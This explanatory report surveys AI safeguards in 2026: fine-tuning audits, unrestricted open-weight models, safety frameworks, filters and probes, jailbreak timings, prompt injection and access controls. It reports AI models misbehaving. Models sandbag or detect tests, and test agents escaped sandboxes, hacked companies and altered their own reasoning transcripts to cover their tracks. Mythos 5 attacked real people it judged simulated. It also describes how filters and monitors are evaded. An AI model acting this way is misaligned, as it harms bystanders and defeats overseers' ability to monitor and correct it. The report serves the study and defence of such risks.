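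*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual first control, in which the provider runs a classifier over the uploaded data and rejects the dataset if too much of it looks harmful. This catches careless attackers, but fine-tuning on a set of examples can do damage even when each one looks innocent. *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), also from FAR.AI, described the safeguards on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning as easy to remove.

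Testing the finished model has a similar weakness. A customer can train a model to behave normally except in response to a kind of request that only the customer knows about. Testing that model with a standard list of harmful questions would then reveal nothing wrong.

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent to investigate each fine-tuning job more like a human inspector would. It could read the training data, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and adapt its tests to anything suspicious it found. They tested it on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits that caught a harmful job, depending on how many false alarms the provider would accept.

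| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful questions only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, standard questions and its own questions | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, its own questions and tests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
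| The same again, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The test used harmful jobs that had already evaded existing defences, so catching 56.2% of them is a real improvement. The agent would presumably catch more of the clumsy attempts. But the figures in the middle column are sensitive to chance, because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless jobs. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one, and one or two unlucky audits could explain the drop to 4.2%. The right-hand column is probably a better guide to which tools help.

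As with a chatbot's filter, false alarms would outnumber real ones on a busy service. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs were malicious, an agent with these rates would catch about 56 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. False alarms are more manageable here than in a chatbot because a customer can wait a day for someone to review a flagged job. Some would also be useful. The agent sometimes gave harmless jobs high risk scores because the fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards, which the teaching-software firm would want to know before it passed the model on to the app firm.

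### Open weights and the companies that host them

None of these controls is available to a developer that has published its model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

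A developer can reduce this risk by releasing a model in stages. It might offer the model first through an API or to a small group, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only once it has fixed what it can. Filtering the training data also helps, because fine-tuning does not easily reverse it. After publication, only companies that distribute copies of the model or run it for customers can still restrict it.

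Hugging Face is the best-known site for distributing models whose safeguards have been removed. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models labelled this way there in July 2026. The site's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is less clear how the policy applies to a model that will simply answer anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, says it turns a model into "an answering machine". Some people who download such models are security researchers or hobbyists.

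In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive cyber work. A month later the same creator still had other unrestricted models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Models from other creators that were marketed for cyberattacks also remained. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed the one version and left the other models up.

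Nobody appears to have measured whether the removal reduced harm, and anyone who wanted a similar model could find one on the same site within minutes. A consistent policy would do more, but it would be hard to enforce because labels identify only the models whose creators disclose what they have done, and testing every upload would be expensive. Researchers are developing methods to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. These methods could help a site find altered copies of a known dangerous model.

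Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control, but some use it very sparingly. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the American start-up Abliteration offers a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals. The company aims it at developers who find the safeguards on mainstream models too cautious, and lists offensive cyber work among its uses. The model still will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, so the company evidently chose to keep some refusals. The voluntary safety checks the US government introduced in August would not have stopped the launch, because they do not cover open models.

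## Whether tests before release stop unsafe launches

Abliteration could offer an unrestricted model because another company had already published the weights. A developer can hold back every copy of a model only until release, and the leading developers promise to test for dangerous abilities by then. These tests have led them to add safeguards to several models and to delay some releases. It is less clear whether a bad result would stop a launch that a company strongly wanted. In 2026, some of the tests themselves caused damage.

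### From a test result to a decision

A developer usually sets out its rules for this decision in a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the process works. The second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though by August the company was writing a replacement. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the steps are roughly these:

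1. OpenAI tests what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists the biological tests for GPT-5. They included written questions on five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, and troubleshooting problems in virology.
2. It compares the results with a threshold. OpenAI rates a model "High" if the model could give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.
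3. It works out which safeguards the rating requires. A model rated High in biology needs strong security during development and, before outsiders can use it, strong protection against misuse.
4. It assesses whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough.
5. It decides. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards the model needs, and OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

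A second threshold, "Critical", sits above High. OpenAI defines both for three kinds of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
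| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research |

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model could pass every test and still tell a pupil how to make toxic gas in a kitchen, so the teaching-software firm and the app firm have to test for that themselves.

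In biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This is sensible because if it compared each new model with last year's, every one might seem to add little, even after several years of small improvements had made a weapon much easier to build.

OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. Nobody in this chain is independent of the company that wants to release the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust is a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to the company's log of policy changes.

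### Thresholds that companies write themselves

A developer that dislikes its own threshold can change it. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary and went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The most important change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take alone from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

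Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers stop to build safeguards while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast development moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may well be right about any single company, but every company can use it, including one that wrongly believes it is among the careful ones. If they all use it, none of them will stop. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

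*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The essay concedes that many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Companies do need to be able to revise these documents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack without human help. A threshold fixed in 2023 might not cover the abilities that matter most in 2026. But pressure to launch makes it hard for a company to judge fairly whether an inconvenient threshold is out of date.

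Vague wording can have the same effect as a revision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' frameworks between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The study found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. A company that copied the best practices found among its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved substantially without new science.

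### What the tests have changed

In 2025, several developers added protections when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. This is the clearest effect of pre-release testing so far. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and tighter security. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists a 25-page report on these protections.

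In these cases an uncertain result was enough to trigger action, which is how a precautionary rule should work. The precautions may have come before they were needed. The Active Site laboratory trial, run that summer on models with their classifiers off, found no significant uplift among novices, although it could easily have missed a modest effect. Adding a filter early means some users have questions refused, but the harm from adding it too late could be far greater.

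These companies had to change the terms of their launches, but none had to give one up. OpenAI's highest threshold has had much the same effect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

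The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards and prepared to release Astra with them. This was consistent with the rule, but OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged when the new safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI has delayed some launches, including that of GPT-6.1 Astra, as EconoTimes reported. According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, in August 2026 the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. The training pauses followed an escape from a test environment, so they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to accidents than that it responds to thresholds.

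Outsiders also test models, but companies seldom show that they have acted on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports released by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

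They then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, only if it was specific and proportionate and the company had publicly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

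Companies acted on at least the other 25 findings. The true number may be higher, because a developer that quietly retrained its model, or fixed a fault without crediting the people who found it, would count as not having responded. Still, a quiet fix is of little use to the teaching-software firm, which cannot tell whether a published weakness remains in the model it is about to adapt. The study also covers outside evaluations, so it cannot show how often a company's own tests changed its release plans.

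The researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Drawing on those industries, they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Without such procedures, an outside evaluation can inform a release decision but cannot stop a release.

### Models that suspect a test

This assumes that the tests measure what they are meant to. The model must perform as well as it can in tests of ability and act as it would in ordinary use in tests of behaviour. A model that detects it is being tested might underperform or behave differently.

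Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were increasingly telling tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. By December, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

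That figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better, since the model may have raised the possibility and then ignored it. The natural way to find out is to compare the cases in which the model suspected a test with those in which it did not. But at 96%, only 40 of every 1,000 test cases would fall in the second group, and those 40 are probably unusual in other ways.

OpenAI's framework covers part of this problem, "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than in real use. If a model does this, OpenAI says it will use testing methods that overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. An upper limit makes sense for an ability such as finding software flaws, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for honesty.

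Some testers read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this too may become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model. They found that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

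Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of the Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

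Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real. Their results support this advice, because a model that can persuade itself that real people are simulated may behave no better when the people are real. When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is therefore still a good reason to worry, and good behaviour is weak evidence of safety.

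### Accidents before release

A release gate also cannot prevent harm from testing or a company's own use of a model before release. OpenAI's rules only partly cover this period. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal use. The Preparedness Framework goes further for the most capable models. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large numbers of staff use it, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development.

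The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several accidents during tests in 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's agents had breached a second company, and that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during their own tests. Meta also disclosed an incident. The AI Security Institute, a government body set up to look for such dangers, had an accident with Mythos 5.

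Several of these tests ran without the usual protections. OpenAI said that it had intentionally left safeguards off, and Anthropic said that its models had run without the safety monitoring and classifiers that it uses on public versions. Some of this is justified, because a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to remove the refusals and filters that would hide it. The Institute similarly gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. But making a test more realistic also increases the damage a model can do if it gets out.

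That reasoning does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only watches should not affect what the model can do. But having a monitor is not enough. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident showed that the company's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, made a broader claim at a press briefing in September. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan is well informed but was not reporting the results of a study, and gave no case in which missing safeguards had caused an incident. The companies' admissions concern cybersecurity tests and do not show how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work.

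Both OpenAI and UK AISI have since changed how they test. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI describes pausing its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, tightening control of internet access, monitoring tests as they run and reconsidering how it designs them. It resumed most of its work around the start of October.

In August OpenAI introduced a rule that flagged work stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, a substantial increase. But when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, stopping the work took two and a half hours, five times the limit.

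### Safety cases before training continues

If accidents can happen during development, a company needs a gate there too. One option is a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) borrows the idea from other safety-critical industries. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give positive reasons to believe that going ahead is safe. Under a threshold, the developer may usually go ahead unless a test finds something alarming.

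Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that is good at hacking. The developer might claim that the training will not harm anyone outside the company, and support this with three narrower claims: the model cannot escape its isolated computers, monitors would notice if it tried, and staff could stop it in time. Each would need its own evidence, such as the findings of a team that spent weeks looking for a way out. A critic can then see which claims have the least support. If the claim that staff could stop the model relied on a 30-minute rule, for example, the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September would be evidence against it.

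In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a gate of this kind for every reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, that the written case must cover the model's training, its isolation from other systems, and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply.

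The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. This is stricter than the release procedure in the 2025 framework, which let leadership reject the safety advisers' recommendation. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during the run, training pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new security hole undermines the case.

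OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them. Every person with a veto works for the company, although its board committee and auditors are supposed to be able to examine the safety case. The senior leader of a training run is held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews, which might make that person more careful or more reluctant to report a problem.

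The main objection to safety cases is that nobody yet knows how to make them rigorous. OpenAI accepts much of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. A developer arguing that the next stage of training is safe has evidence mainly from earlier stages, when the model could do less, whereas an engineer arguing that a wing will hold can rely on well-understood physics and long experience with similar wings.

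Much of that evidence is the clean test record that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises. Such a record is much weaker evidence than it seems if the model suspected it was being tested in nearly every case. A formal document with an unconvincing argument can also be worse than no document if it makes senior staff overconfident.

Even so, an imperfect safety case can be useful if it leads someone to block a launch. The dissent report is probably the most valuable part of OpenAI's proposal because it doesn't depend on anyone proving that the model is safe. The critic only has to find one unsupported claim. But a critic can challenge only what the case mentions. Before the Hugging Face incident, a safety case for the agents' isolation might have described the barriers in detail but omitted the internal software service that the agents used to get past them.

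Reviewers may also have to ask whether the model has interfered with the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and could manipulate it. There has already been a small example. Sam Manning, another researcher at GovAI, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. OpenAI's proposal now requires developers to store records of their agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

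## Whether filters and access limits hold in use

No test before release can cover everything that millions of people will type into a model. Developers therefore filter requests and answers, and limit who may use the most sensitive abilities. The best filters make it slow and difficult to get weapons information out of a model, and they block very few honest users. Expert testers still get past them, and some widely used products have had much weaker protection.

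### The path of a request

If the homework app had every control of this kind, the pupil's question about making a toxic gas would go through five steps:

1. The app checks the account. A fourteen-year-old's account might have stricter settings than a teacher's.
2. An input filter scores the question and can block it before it reaches the model.
3. The model writes an answer, or refuses if its safety training works.
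4. An output filter scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it.
5. The app shows the answer, or cuts it off and shows a refusal instead.

Commercial systems are more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models released in July, describes two sets of filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the first, a fast classifier flags conversations about these subjects. A slower language model, trained to apply OpenAI's rules, then classifies the risk the answer poses and blocks the most dangerous kinds. The second set monitors the internal activity of the two larger models as they write. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check determines whether to continue.

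OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity conversations in a set of deliberately difficult examples. Many of the examples were borderline, so the system might catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. The figures don't measure how often the system flags harmless conversations by mistake.

### Filters that read text

Anthropic has published unusually full results for its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained from a "constitution", here a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. The permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include buying, purifying and mass-producing restricted chemicals. The pupil's first question would clearly pass. The second might too, because the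 list is about weapons, so the app firm would still need its own filter.

A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known tricks for evading filters, while another model generates new attacks. The classifiers train on all of this and a large collection of harmless text. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

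Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The best participant got six answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's.

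The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In automated tests with attacks that the classifiers had not been trained on, this version cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this version with its modest increases in refusals and computing.

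The contest also showed that a filter can make the right decision and still fail if the software around it acts too slowly. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

### Probes that read internal activity

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further attacks revealed in the 2025 design. Some attackers broke up a forbidden question so that the input filter did not recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that could not see the question. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Two of them lowered its score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other, but Cunningham and colleagues expected that attackers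 could find versions that reduced performance less.

Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a smaller classifier that checks everything first and passes on only the tenth it flags as suspicious. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

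The largest reduction in computation came from *activation probes*. As a language model writes, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds little computation. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

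Training a probe is difficult because the training data labels a whole exchange as harmful even if its first half is innocent. A simple training method would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

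| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

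A weakness counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no attack that worked on all eight. If the 2025 filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new filters would add less than 1%.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to beat than the 2025 design. If both were equally easy to beat, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The refusal rate has also fallen less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

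A refusal rate of 0.05% is still one request in 2,000, and most of those refusals will be mistakes if real attacks are rare. They may also affect some users more than others, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The average refusal rate across all traffic would barely rise even if the filter frequently refused virologists' harmless requests.

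Only someone who runs the model can read the activations a probe needs, so the app firm cannot add a probe to a model it rents through an API. The developer has to train a new probe for each model, because the same idea can produce different activations in different models.

### How long experts need

Independent testers have had more success than the participants in Anthropic's contests. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their programme also broke the third design in the table, with considerable effort and automated tools.

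The time that experts need is therefore more informative than whether they succeed.

| System tested by the Institute | Forbidden subject | Time to develop a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

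The first attack used a trick that was already public, while the second required a new one. A novice would need far longer than seven hours to invent something similar, so the improvement probably helps most against novices. A well-funded group can easily have an expert work on an attack for a day. If someone publishes the method, others can copy it until the developer blocks it.

Protection also depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), from the Institute, compares five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have given biology more attention, and fewer legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones in biology than in many other subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute attributes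 the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The cybersecurity safeguards faced harder tests. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the Institute tried, and that the Institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its rules, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, none of which real attackers have. With this help, the Institute broke the cybersecurity safeguards in every round without making the model noticeably less capable, and it expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

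OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks shows that fixing a known attack is easier than preventing the next one. The automated search used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The best jailbreak succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, compared with 83% without them. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, that attack's success rate fell to zero, but the Institute's testers used other methods.

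Safeguards differ just as much between companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. An attacker would therefore have good reason to choose one of the weaker models. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 does not contradict the Institute's, because the Institute had special access and used a different test.

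People do not always agree on whether a filter has failed. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs came from another model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may be right, but outsiders cannot judge without seeing the outputs, and publishing them could be dangerous if the researcher is right.

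### Prompt injection and repeated tries

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for the user. For example, an attacker could add hidden text to a page that the homework app reads for an essay, instructing the model to send the pupil's name and school to a stranger. Checking the pupil's identity would not prevent this, because the pupil is not the attacker.

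Attackers succeed less often than they did in November 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put their success rate at about half within ten tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate within 15 tries of 8.5% for Astra, released in September, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. The security company Gray Swan ran the test with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests.

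The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% is a fair comparison because both models faced the same attacks, but the drop from half isn't, since the earlier figure comes from different tests. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held before Astra's release, so attackers who could study Astra and adapt to it might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

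An attack that rarely works on a single try can still be likely to work at least once over many tries. If each of *n* independent tries has a probability *p* of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per try, an attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. The right-hand column below uses 0.21%, Astra's failure rate per query in OpenAI's own indirect-injection test.

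| Number of tries | 5% chance per try | 0.21% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 40% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |
| 200 | More than 99.9% | 34% |

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, that one failure does not make the next more likely, and that nobody stops the attacker. Real attacks can violate any of these assumptions. Suppose that half of an attacker's targets are impossible to break and each try at the other half has a 10% chance of success. The average is still 5% per try, but after 50 tries at each target the attacker will have broken only about half of them, rather than the 92% given by the formula.

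VentureBeat reports measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 that show this pattern. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a more than 99% chance of at least one success within 25 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so what a model can read and do may matter more than which filter protects it.

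An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. Many common benchmarks miss this because they send each harmful request once and count the refusals. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared such tests with longer conversations and found that the two ranked the models differently. A company that chose the model with the best single-try score might not get the one that best resists a persistent user.

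### Who gets access

A firm can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who loses the account after ten flagged attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 92% after 50. This works only if the attacker cannot open another account, which is one reason to check identities.

A firm that knows who is asking also has some of the context that a request lacks. OpenAI runs two programmes that use this information. In Trusted Access for Cyber, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. Members get more help with work such as analysing malware and testing fixes. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, presumably because a stolen account would give a criminal the same privileges. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted organisations,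 and OpenAI reviews how they intend to use the model. Neither programme removes monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help.

These programmes let a developer set strict rules for the public without refusing every vaccine researcher. Like Wybitul's proposal, they leave out biologists who have no institution. Some people will also lack documents that OpenAI accepts, or will not want to hand them over. OpenAI also restricts access in countries it considers high-risk, even though some security researchers there do the same defensive work as those elsewhere. An insider at an approved laboratory who intends to misuse the model would still pass every check.

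A developer can also stage access. OpenAI first gave Astra to a restricted group inside the company and later opened it to more staff. In cybersecurity, giving trusted users early access might let them repair software before criminals get a model that can attack it. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that the defenders' advantage might shrink as models improved.

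Access can also vary within a single product. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that its systems classify as higher risk. It also lets businesses using its API attach an identifier to each end user. If the app firm did this, OpenAI could restrict one pupil who kept asking for weapons instructions without cutting off the whole school. But the identifier is optional, and it does not show whether the app firm has checked anyone's age.

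Some companies now offer a weaker model instead of refusing requests. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as its earlier ones, and acknowledged that this would inconvenience honest users. It lets them retry blocked requests on a less capable model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic similarly switches users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags a problem, and tells them so. Anthropic had also planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's help with developing frontier models, which would have left users unable to report mistaken interventions, but it gave up the secrecy within 48 hours after a strong public reaction.

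### Sexualised images made with Grok

Most of these results come from tests. A rare case from ordinary use began on 29 December 2025, when X launched an image-editing feature for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. *Grok Unleashed*, an investigation by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that simple requests were enough, without a jailbreak.

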